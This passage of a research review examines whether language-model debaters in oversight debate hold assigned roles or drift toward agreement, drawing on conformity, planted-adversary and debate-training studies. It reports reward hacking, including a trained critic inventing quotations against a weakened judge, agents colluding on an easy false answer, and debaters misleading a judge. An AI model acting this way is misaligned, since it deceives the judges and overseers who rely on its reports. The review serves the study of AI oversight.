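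The second probe asks how far the member still agrees with the paragraph it wrote earlier, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The expected rating is

μ = 1·*p*(1) + 2·*p*(2) + … + 7·*p*(7).

The member gives this rating twice, once with the partner's actual argument in the input and once with filler of about the same length in its place. The filler is a repeated sentence about a moderator noting the time. The difference, μ(argument) − μ(filler), isolates the effect of what the partner wrote.

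Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after an objection, but in only 1 of 87 after strong agreement from the partner. Inkling's most likely rating stayed at the top in 44 of 52 cases after an objection, so the softening is not universal. The partner's argument weakened Qwen's commitment to its reasons and wording but barely changed its conclusion. The forced challenges had the same but stronger effect on Qwen, lowering its expected rating from 6.76 to 5.54.

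This offers another reading of the 20-turn debates described earlier, in which models with assigned sides rated themselves as increasingly neutral. Agreement ratings can show weakening support that a forced choice between two answers would miss, so those debaters might still have picked their assigned side if asked to choose. However, a move all the way to neutral would be harder to dismiss than a small shift from "completely" to "mostly".

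*Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that agents that change their stated answer to match a majority still represent their original premise internally. For a researcher who can inspect the model's internal states, this is a sign that the original view survives, but a judge who reads only the transcript would see an agent that gave in. The paper's free debates ran for three rounds between copies of one model.

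### Chosen positions and short exchanges

Members of these committees chose their own positions, so their prior beliefs and earlier statements favored the same answer. Even the hostile instruction allowed them to agree if convinced. By contrast, the debate prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) forbids debaters from conceding or abandoning their stance.

An assigned role that conflicts with the model's own judgment can fail even before a debate partner responds. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) gave models a fact-check and had them comment on 30 political statements from a critical, balanced or charitable standpoint. A grading model recognized the assigned standpoint in 80 percent of the critical texts but only 10 percent of the charitable ones. This was partly because the prompt gave the fact-check priority over the role. Even so, we cannot infer from the high stability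 of chosen positions that assigned ones are equally stable.

In Qian's study, only the forced challengers had to argue a side they might not hold. Their replies show that a recent model will argue the opposing side when asked. But each challenger wrote only one forced reply, and the debate ended after the partner answered, so the study did not test whether the challenger would have kept opposing.

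The debates' short length is just as serious a limitation. Each member of a pair replied only twice. Answers changed no more often in the longer chains among groups of three, but five turns among three members still average fewer than two replies each. If the risk of switching stayed at 5 percent per reply, about 54 percent of members would switch at least once in a thirty-turn debate between two agents. The near-certain probabilities in layer D give some reason to expect the risk to fall after the first turn, but a few turns can't establish that it does. Some of the observed switches may also have nothing to do with the partner, since *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that models change some answers when they reconsider alone.

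A stable answer is also limited reassurance for oversight debate, because the option that stayed fixed was in a private field that no other member saw. The reply, which a judge would read, changed with the tone instruction. A debater could record answer B in every round while telling the judge that its opponent's case is persuasive. It would count as unchanged in layers C and E, but it would no longer be doing its job. Layers A and B are closer to what a judge needs, and the effect of the instructions there is encouraging in one respect. If a single paragraph can cut strong agreement from around 90 percent to under 20 percent, a designer has considerable control over how readily debaters agree, at least over a few turns.

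### Confidence that rises under opposition

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that debaters grew more confident as the debate went on, whereas their confidence should have fallen if hearing an opponent weakened their conviction. They assigned ten models to the proposition or opposition side of six policy motions and ran 60 three-round debates, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory.

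The two sides wrote each round's speeches simultaneously. Each debater therefore placed its first bet before reading anything from its opponent and its last after reading two opposing speeches. The average bet rose from 72.9 to 77.7 and then to 83.3 percent. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished with more than 75 percent confidence, although only one could win.

A belief that the opponent was a weaker model does not fully explain the increase. When each model debated a copy of itself and was told that the opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1 percent, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal.

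Debaters may have bet more because they always bet just after writing a speech that their opponent had not yet answered, so each had seen one more speech for its own side than against it. But this advantage was one speech in every round, so it does not readily explain an increase in the bets from round to round.

The result counts against a simple version of the drift account, in which each opposing message makes a debater more doubtful. It is particularly relevant because the sides were assigned and only one could win, unlike in Qian's committees. Still, a bet on winning does not measure belief in one's side, since a lawyer can expect to win a case she thinks is wrong. A debater can also expect to win while conceding points that a judge would find decisive. Prasad and Nguyen required each rebuttal to quote the opponent's claim and answer it, which may have kept the debaters arguing. The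 models date from early 2025 or before, and three speeches are too few to show whether confidence would eventually level off or fall.

### Agents told never to concede

Some researchers instruct one agent to argue for a wrong answer, mainly to see how it affects the honest agents. These experiments could also show how long a model keeps an adversarial role, if the researchers check whether the agent followed its instructions.

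Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, checked whether assigned roles lasted. Their councils had three fairly small models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, and deliberated for three rounds. Every member proposed an answer in the first round and could propose, challenge or concede in the next two. The researchers told one or two members to argue against the correct answer, to choose whichever wrong answer they could best defend, and never to concede to a defense of the correct one, "however persuasive".

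On true/false questions with one planted member, 91.6 percent of that member's first-round proposals opposed the correct answer, compared with 90.4 percent across the rounds. With two planted members, the figures were 87.0 and 86.5 percent. On medical questions with the options yes, no and maybe, compliance was essentially complete. On four-option exam questions, compliance was 99.8 percent with one planted member and 94.3 percent with two, and it did not decline in either case.

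Planted members that took up the role hardly ever abandoned it within three rounds. Stan and Napoletano suggest that strong correct arguments occasionally persuaded the planted members, but most of the disobedience began in the first round, before those members had read anyone's argument. It more likely came from a conflict with the model's own answer. The true/false format may have made that conflict worse by leaving only one wrong answer to defend.

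The compliance rate counts only proposals, so it would not fall if a planted member conceded to the correct answer and then proposed nothing more. A separate count of concessions covers the exam questions with two planted members. On those questions, the planted members conceded to each other 34 times and to the correct answer 6 times. So the instruction never to concede was effective, though they did not always follow it.

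Results from a preliminary version of the instruction are more worrying for oversight debate. When Stan and Napoletano assigned a specific wrong letter on the exam questions, the model still argued against the correct answer, but about 75 percent of the time it defended a different wrong answer of its own choosing. Oversight debate usually assigns a particular answer, and if a debater switched to one that was easier to defend, the judge would not get the comparison they were supposed to make.

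The honest members were less steady than the planted ones. With one adversary present, they switched to its answer at rates of 11 percent on the true/false questions, 19 percent on the medical questions and 3 percent on the exam questions. They had no instruction to hold out, so some of these switches may have been honest reconsideration of a hard question. But the rates are well above what one would expect if models almost never changed an answer once they had stated it.

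An adversarial role can also fail completely from the start. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft constitutions for a community of AI agents in a five-phase debate, with one model playing every character. Half of the 40 sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. The Z-AI model's Hegemon voted against 94 percent of the provisions, but those played by Mistral and Elephant Alpha voted for all of them, and their opening proposals were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones. An observer who looked only at the final votes might have concluded that the other characters had worn these Hegemons down, so a researcher needs to know whether a model played its role at the start to tell whether the role weakened.

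Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran longer exchanges with three agents and five rounds. The planted agent had to commit to a wrong answer, usually one prepared in advance, and defend it briefly without checking it. The researchers verified that the agent gave a wrong answer in the first round, but only to decide which cases to include. They describe its failure rate as "not a measurement of interest" and do not report how reliably it kept to the answer afterwards.

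One planted agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no usable answer in 24 percent of its first rounds because it kept re-verifying the problem until it ran out of space. In about half of these failures, it stated the assigned wrong answer in its text but never submitted it. In the other half, it remained stuck in its checks despite instructions to skip them.

The honest agents' accuracy is only indirect evidence about whether the planted agent kept to its role in later rounds. When two honest Llama-3.1-70B agents debated hard mathematics problems with a planted agent, their accuracy fell from 44 percent before they read one another's answers to 34 percent a round later and 22 percent at the end. The planted agent may have kept to its role throughout. But the honest agents could also have repeated its error to each other after the first exchange, in which case accuracy would have kept falling even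 if the planted agent had given up its role.

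## The case that rewards and rules keep debaters apart

The planted agents in the experiments above argued for wrong answers because a prompt told them to, and they lost nothing if they stopped. Irving and colleagues instead proposed oversight debate as a way to train models. Two agents debate each other many times, and training reinforces whatever helped the winner. On this view, debaters oppose each other because they are rewarded for winning, so how a prompted debater loses its role is weak evidence of how a trained one would behave.

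### Why conceding loses

If the winner of the 2018 game gets +1 and the loser −1, the payoffs always add up to zero, and a debater whose chance of winning is *p* can expect

*p*·(+1) + (1 − *p*)·(−1) = 2*p* − 1.

In the vacation debate, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If Bob concedes, Alice wins and he gets −1. If he instead mentions the expedited passport service, and this has a 30 percent chance of winning over the judge, his expected payoff is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, which is 0.6 better than conceding. In general, if his chance of winning is *p*, continuing is better by 2*p*, so conceding is a mistake whenever he has any chance of winning. Alice's friendliness and the length of the transcript matter only if they change *p*. When *p* reaches zero, conceding doesn't lower his payoff, and Irving and colleagues expect debates to end this way, with one side resigning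 because it has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

This argument applies to conceding the debate, not to conceding a point. A debater that admits a small error may seem more credible and so raise *p*, in which case the payoff favors the admission. A debater could also agree with its opponent early and attack in its last turn, since only the verdict affects the payoff. A well-trained debater might therefore make many concessions while trying to win throughout.

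The payoff also doesn't guarantee that the agents defend opposite answers, because in the original game they may choose the same one. Holding a debater to its first answer requires a rule. Irving and colleagues tested such a rule in a game about images of handwritten digits, in which two debaters revealed six pixels in total to an automated judge. The honest debater won 74.4 percent of the games when the liar could adapt its answer, and 88.9 percent when the liar had to name a digit in advance. These debaters were search programs with no tendency to agree with anyone, so the experiment shows why the rule is useful but doesn't test whether a language model would keep arguing well under it.

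Irving and colleagues' larger hope is that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own. This hope assumes that lying to the particular judge is harder than refuting a lie, and that the agents are about equally strong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that honesty must still be the equilibrium for agents with realistic computing power, so that training can reach it.

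Training must also stay near the equilibrium once it gets there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. An agent in this cycle would lose part of its role during training, even if it kept to that role within each debate.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

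Best-of-*N* sampling can imitate some of the effect of training without changing the model. A debater writes *N* drafts of an argument, another model rates how persuasive they are, and only the top draft enters the debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used this method with up to 16 drafts and GPT-4-Turbo as the rater. They ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness most, and picking among drafts worked better than revising a draft in response to criticism.

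Selection should make open concessions rare. If each draft independently has probability *c* of conceding and the rater always ranks concessions last, a concession is selected only when all *N* drafts concede, which has probability *c*ᴺ. With 16 drafts and *c* at 50 percent, this happens about once in 65,000 turns. If a long transcript pushed *c* up to 95 percent, it would happen in 44 percent of turns. Selection could therefore hide a growing tendency to concede until nearly every draft conceded.

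In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied selection to both sides of a debate about a proposed solution. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in solution *a* after reading critique *c*, the method approximates the solution that achieves

max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)],

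meaning the one that best survives its most damaging critique. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than selecting on the judge's opinion alone. Choosing the most damaging critiques, however, added no significant improvement over using ordinary ones. This is awkward for the designers' view, since it suggests that a prompted critic may already do most of the useful work. But the experiments covered few problems, and each critic spoke only once, so it had no opportunity to lose its role.

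### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a chat version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate. It first learned the format from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself on reading-comprehension questions, with assigned answers and two speeches per side.

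Whenever the side in training had to speak, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training pushed the model to prefer speech *y*₀ to speech *y*₁ with probability

σ(7 × [*r*(*y*₀) − *r*(*y*₁)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose that a speech conceding the main point leaves the judge 20 percent confident in the speaker's answer, while one that contests the point leaves the judge 60 percent confident. The difference is 0.4, and σ(2.8) is about 0.94, so the model learns to prefer the second speech strongly. Both speeches always defended the same answer, so the model could never earn a reward by changing sides.

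After two iterations of this training, the model won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 percent at the start. It also quoted about twice as much text from the story. But Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation mattered, because the judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and could not answer the other. The debaters had become better at supporting a position, but the experiment gives little evidence that they also improved at attacking one.

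More recent work bears directly on concessions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward, and reward hacking means exploiting the grader's mistakes. One model played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If a fraction *r* of the votes called her answer correct, Alice received *r* and Bob received 1 − *r*. These rewards add up to one, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game, since doubling each reward and subtracting one gives 2*r* − 1 and −(2*r* − 1).

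Bob's usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He conceded frequently early in training but rarely by the end. Another version asked him for the strongest evidence against Alice and told him never to suggest that her solution was correct. Training produced the same adversarial behavior under both prompts. This is the clearest evidence for the designers' view, because the reward made Bob concede less often even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. But the finding comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, not a count of concessions.

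The result is also uncomfortable, because the payoff kept Bob opposing Alice even when there was nothing to oppose. At the peak of training, about 75 percent of Alice's answers were correct, so an honest reviewer would have confirmed most of them. Bob instead learned to point out skipped steps, some of them genuine, and to quibble about the wording of the problem. When the researchers made the judge weaker, he also invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question.

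In a version with a third turn, Alice could answer Bob before the weakened judge decided. She did not soften toward him, and she learned during training to use bold type, capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues also matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other to check for the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared, and saw no clear sign of it.

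### Different jobs instead of opposite answers

By the payoff argument, a debater has no reason to continue if it has no reply that could win, and an opponent can sometimes cause this deliberately. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which, so he loses even though he is right.

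Their protocol gives Bob a different job. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, doesn't defend an answer and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. The next round breaks down that subclaim in the same way, and human judgment settles the last one. Apart from a scaling factor and an opening reward, Alice receives in each round

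*s* × (*z* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability for the subclaim and *s* is +1 if Alice called it too low, 0 if about right and −1 if too high. The value *z* is 1 if the subclaim holds up, according to Bob's estimates in the next round or human judgment in the last, and 0 otherwise. Bob receives the negative of Alice's reward.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw to avoid losing on average. If he had instead agreed with everything by giving each subclaim a probability of 1, and Alice had known which one was false, she could have called that probability too high and gained a full point once the subclaim was shown to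 be false.

Bob therefore has no position to abandon, and the payoff penalizes agreement only when it is unjustified. If he drifted toward Alice, his probabilities would become inaccurate, which is easier to measure than a change of tone. He could still stop doing his job, for instance by raising his estimates because Alice writes persuasively.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly almost all the time in equilibrium if she can break most questions into subclaims she knows the answers to. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem. The proof covers players that respond almost optimally to the payoffs, so a developer can't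 use it to predict whether a language model trained as an estimator would resist a persuasive prover.

### Prompts and old habits

Most debate experiments still rely on prompts alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for assigned statements over three rounds. Their prompt makes winning the primary objective and includes the rule "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." But a model that only receives this prompt isn't rewarded for winning, because the verdict doesn't change its parameters.

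A defender of debate can therefore object that the echoing buyers and the debaters who drifted toward neutral were untrained. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to favorable results. The planted agents that almost never conceded were also following a prompt, so they aren't evidence about trained debaters either. For now, the case that rewards keep debaters apart rests mainly on the few experiments that used rewards in training.

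A model's earlier training to be honest and agreeable might also outlast the new reward. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, and once wrote in its solution that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training, the reward had overridden the instruction, as it had the Honest Broker prompt, and Alice solved the problems as well as a version without the instruction.

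However, this also shows that a reward can make a debater abandon its role. Alice was assigned to give wrong answers, but she stopped because right answers won more often. A reward preserves an assigned role only if it is given for playing that role. Arnesen and colleagues ensured this by scoring each speech according to the judge's confidence in the assigned answer.

These tests also set the reward against a prompt, which is probably easier to override than a trained habit. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehavior to future work. Their model had been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), but it was not a finished commercial assistant. Arnesen and colleagues did start from a chat model, and it learned to win, but they don't report how often it conceded before and after training. A habit of conceding could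 also block learning, because reinforcement compares better attempts with worse ones, and a model that conceded in every attempt would give the training nothing to reinforce.

The trained debates were short as well. The model of Arnesen and colleagues spoke twice per debate, and in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Bob spoke once and Alice at most twice. Training at this length can reward a good second speech, but it doesn't test whether a debater would still keep to its role in a fifteenth. Designers may not need longer debates, though. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters were prompted, not trained, found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. If a critic's opening statement gives the judge nearly all the benefit of the debate, designers can end the debate before the critic has time to drift from its role.

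### When two copies can agree

Two copies of a model might also do better by agreeing than by arguing. If the designer adds a bonus *b* for each debater whenever they agree, even a tiny bonus makes agreement better for both. Equally matched copies each win half their debates, so their expected payoff from arguing is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, while agreeing gives each of them *b*. Under a strictly zero-sum payoff, no agreement can benefit both. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the agents could collude on statements that sounded consistent but were false.

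A zero-sum payoff still permits agreement if the agents choose their own answers. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyzes agents that answer one after another and argue only if they disagree. An agent earns a point if a person selects it, and the person selects at random among the agents that gave the winning answer. Under these rules, two agents choosing between two answers can agree if one answer is easier to support and a debate would last long enough for the evidence to decide it.

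If the first agent gives the easier answer, the second loses by opposing it but gets half a point on average by copying it. If the first gives the harder answer, the second gives the easier one and wins. Both therefore give the easier answer, even if it is false, and no debate occurs. This happens even though the game is zero-sum, in that the agents' points always add up to one. Sornwanee also gives each agent a small stake in whether the person is right. When three agents each gain slightly if the person is wrong, all three give the wrong answer. Assigning opposite positions, or making one agent a dedicated critic, prevents this kind of agreement.

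Most of the evidence from language models comes from games other than debate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a game about sharing a network and another about companies choosing how much to produce. When the prompts covered several rounds and stated that the game was not zero-sum, the agents tended to maximize their combined payoff instead of moving toward a Nash equilibrium. A debate prompt that allows both sides to win might have a similar effect. Some designers want debaters to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives both debaters the same goal of reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, because competing debaters sometimes used fake evidence and overconfident claims.

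Two oversight experiments come close to testing this question. Elasky and colleagues let both debaters win or both lose, but did not train them on the outcome. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, and those runs did no better than training without a critic. That comparison measures performance, so it doesn't show whether the agents had begun to settle for draws. A direct test would train two copies of a model in a judged debate, give both a small reward for agreeing, and count how often they stopped arguing.

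## Whether a changed answer is a concession

A count of how often agents change their answers doesn't show why they changed them. If a model answers B, reads its partner's case for A, and then answers A, it may have conceded. But it might also have answered A on a second try with no partner, because models choose their words partly at random and a request to look at a question again hints that the first answer was wrong. All three views of role loss rely on such counts, so they all depend on how many of the changes a partner caused.

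### The same agent with and without peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues ran peer debates among five copies of GPT-4o. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Each copy first answered 4,900 questions alone. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of these, and 1,040 of those had complete data. With five copies per question, this gave 5,200 copy–question pairs.

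Each agent then answered again under three conditions:

- Alone, the agent saw the question, its own first answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- With peers' answers, it also saw which options the other four agents had chosen.
- With peers' reasoning, it also saw their explanations.

The three requests were separate and started from the same first answer, so an agent's reply in one condition could not affect its reply in another. Agents changed their answers in 36.98 percent of pairs when they worked alone and had nobody to yield to. They did so in 46.85 percent of pairs when shown peers' answers and 50.56 percent when shown peers' reasoning.

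A researcher who ran only the second condition would find 2,436 changed answers and might call them all conformity. But in 1,342 of these pairs, the agent had also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same option. Of the other 1,094 changes, 134 were to an option that no peer had chosen. That leaves 960 that meet Hao and colleagues' strict test for conformity, in which the agent keeps its answer when alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing it. Since 1,923 agents changed alone, the strict conformity rate among the rest is

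960 / (5,200 − 1,923) = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3 percent.

The same experiment can therefore support very different claims about how much agents yield.

| What counts as yielding to peers' answers | Pairs | Share of all 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer | 2,436 | 46.8% |
| A change to an answer that a peer gave | 2,141 | 41.2% |
| A change to a peer's answer by an agent that was stable alone | 960 | 18.5% |
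| The increase in changes over the solo condition | 513 | 9.9% |

The last row is smaller than the one above it because peers also prevented some changes. In 581 pairs, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing the other answers. Simple subtraction cancels these cases against those in which peers caused a change, so it hides influence in both directions.

Even the strict count is only an estimate, because each agent had just one solo run. An agent that kept its answer in that run might have changed it in another, so its switch in the peer condition could be chance. The solo run does identify unsteady answers fairly well. Agents that changed alone also changed when shown peers' answers in 70 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for agents that were stable alone. But only repeated solo runs could show how much of that 33 percent was also unsteadiness. The strict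 count can also miss concessions, because it excludes every agent that changed alone, including any that would have yielded to its peers anyway.

### Why the rates vary so much

The solo rate of 37 percent comes from questions on which copies of GPT-4o had already disagreed, and the agent saw only its earlier answer, not the reasoning behind it, so the rate does not describe GPT-4o in general. The wording of the request also mattered. Hao and colleagues showed the model its earlier answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It changed 8.8 percent of them when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent when asked to "reconsider."

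The researchers also took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and showed it three peers supporting a wrong option and one supporting the right option. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5 percent of these 14,055 cases. They included many easy questions, whereas the main experiment covered only disputed ones. A conformity rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers selected the questions.

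Models also differ greatly. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91 percent of its answers when alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07 percent alone and 47.83 percent with peers' answers in view. Yet in the roughly 437 pairs where Qwen3-Plus was stable alone, it switched to a peer's answer in 169, or about 39 percent, compared with about 22 percent for DeepSeek. So Qwen3-Plus was both the least steady model when alone and the most likely to adopt a peer's answer when its own had seemed stable. Comparing only its overall rates of change would suggest instead that peers made it less likely to yield. An experiment without a solo condition could not distinguish unsteadiness from yielding to peers.

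### Peers do have an influence

The new answer also helps show why an agent changed. If an agent were merely unsteady, its new answers should be spread over several options. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports tests of 23 models with peers who asserted a wrong answer. On MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, one such peer reversed 11.2 percent of a model's correct answers, and four who agreed with each other reversed 22.8 percent. With four peers, 83.6 percent of the abandoned answers moved to the option that the peers had named. On SimpleQA, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, they replaced 87.9 percent of the abandoned answers with the peers' exact wording, which would be very unlikely by chance.

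An agent that adopts a peer's answer may be responding to good reasons, to bad ones, or simply to the presence of an argument. Hao and colleagues compared these by showing a single peer's wrong answer in four forms: alone, with an assertion that it was correct, with empty text that resembled reasoning, or with a plausible but false argument about the question. The empty text included claims that the option fitted the overall context and that there was no clear reason to exclude it.

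| Form of the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with an assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with an argument about the actual question. Debaters in an oversight debate write such arguments, so a test that shows agents only their peers' answers probably understates the pressure on a debater.

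However, the high rates for GPT-4o don't describe ordinary debates. The researchers selected cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and they told each model that it had earlier given the correct answer. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had actually given the wrong answer that the peer now proposed, so some of its apparent concessions were returns to its own earlier answer.

### The evidence that convergence does harm

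Several studies conclude that agents in peer debates agree too readily and end up with worse answers. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute this to sycophancy between agents. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted the state of each debate into four types:

- positive agreement, in which all agents give the correct answer
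- negative agreement, in which all agents give the same wrong answer
- positive disagreement, in which the agents differ and at least one is correct
- negative disagreement, in which the agents differ and all are wrong.

*Disagreement collapse* occurs when a debate starts in positive disagreement and does not end in positive agreement. The collapse rate is

(debates that start in positive disagreement and end in any other state than positive agreement) / (debates that start in positive disagreement).

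On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the collapse rate was 81.7 percent for two Qwen agents and 86.4 percent for two Llama agents. Both pairs were slightly less accurate than a single agent. With three agents, the collapse rate fell to between 43 and 52 percent.

Despite its name, "collapse" is defined to include debates in which neither agent gave in. If one agent defends the correct answer through all five rounds and the other never accepts it, the debate counts as a collapse. Two oversight debaters who never abandoned their assigned answers, one right and one wrong, would have a collapse rate of 100 percent. The rate measures whether peer debate reached its goal, so it can't be used to measure role loss.

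Yao and colleagues also measured yielding more directly by having GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 100, how far each agent copied the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the CommonsenseQA setups, this score correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned a correct answer. But the grader's instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others, so changed answers probably raised the score by themselves. The experiment also had no solo condition.

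Yao and colleagues found that the sycophancy score was lowest in the first round and rose later, and they recommend stopping after two or three rounds. This supports the view that roles weaken with length. But the researchers scored agents only where the agents disagreed, and the questions still in dispute in round five are not a random sample of those disputed in round one. If the later questions are harder, agents may copy more because they are less sure rather than because the conversation is longer.

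The paper takes its title from experiments that varied how agreeable the agents were. Eight system prompts ranged from a "troublemaker" at level 1 to a "peacemaker" at level 8. The troublemaker prompt was mild, instructing the agent to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. The peacemaker prompt instructed it to please the other agents, sacrificing accuracy if necessary.

Yao and colleagues tried 45 combinations of levels for two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy ranged from 81.98 percent, with two peacemakers, to 83.87 percent. They also tried 81 combinations for a Qwen agent and a Llama agent. Accuracy ranged from 78.95 to 82.06 percent, and two troublemakers did best. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points. Many of the best setups paired an agreeable agent with a more independent one, which Yao and colleagues take to mean that a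 debate needs some willingness to give way. That is plausible, but the best of 45 or 81 similar results will be partly due to luck. The poor results for pairs of peacemakers are easier to trust because there was reason to expect them in advance.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield studied which way answers changed during debate. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in every group. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent. Some groups improved, especially on school mathematics, but overall more answers changed from correct to incorrect than the reverse.

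Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but an answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to be one the model would not repeat if asked again. Hao and colleagues' data help separate these explanations because they include only agents whose answers were stable when they worked alone. Among these, agents with a correct answer abandoned it for a peer's wrong one 68.4 percent of the time when all four peers disagreed with them, and 6.3 percent of the time when three peers agreed. Being the only agent with an answer therefore seems to matter even when that answer is fairly stable.

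*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* prompted each agent for "an updated answer" that used the others' reasoning as advice. If the word "reconsider" can nearly double the number of changes, a request for an update may have caused some of these changes too. Wynn and colleagues also tried a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer. The number of harmful changes didn't fall, and in many cases it rose, but the payoff existed only in the prompt.

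### A control with unrelated reasoning

A solo run removes the peers but also shortens the prompt, and a longer prompt might make a model change its answer whatever the prompt contains. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) controlled for this in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on difficult mathematics and science questions. Depending on the condition, agents read their peers' answers and reasoning, revised alone, or read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems.

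Debate never did significantly better than both controls for the three small models in the main experiment. Teams of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8 percent on the mathematics questions after debate, 61.0 percent after solo revision and 63.2 percent after reading unrelated reasoning. On the science questions, the figures were 60.7, 66.7 and 65.0 percent. The unrelated text was coherent, so it may have reminded agents of useful arithmetic, but it could not have persuaded them of an answer to the question.

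This is better evidence of harm than a comparison with the vote before debate, but the harm need not come from agents giving up correct answers under pressure. On the mathematics questions, Qwen agents abandoned a correct answer 6.9 percent of the time after reading their peers, 6.2 percent when revising alone and 7.1 percent after reading unrelated reasoning. Without the last two figures, a reader might have attributed all of the abandoned answers to the peers' influence.

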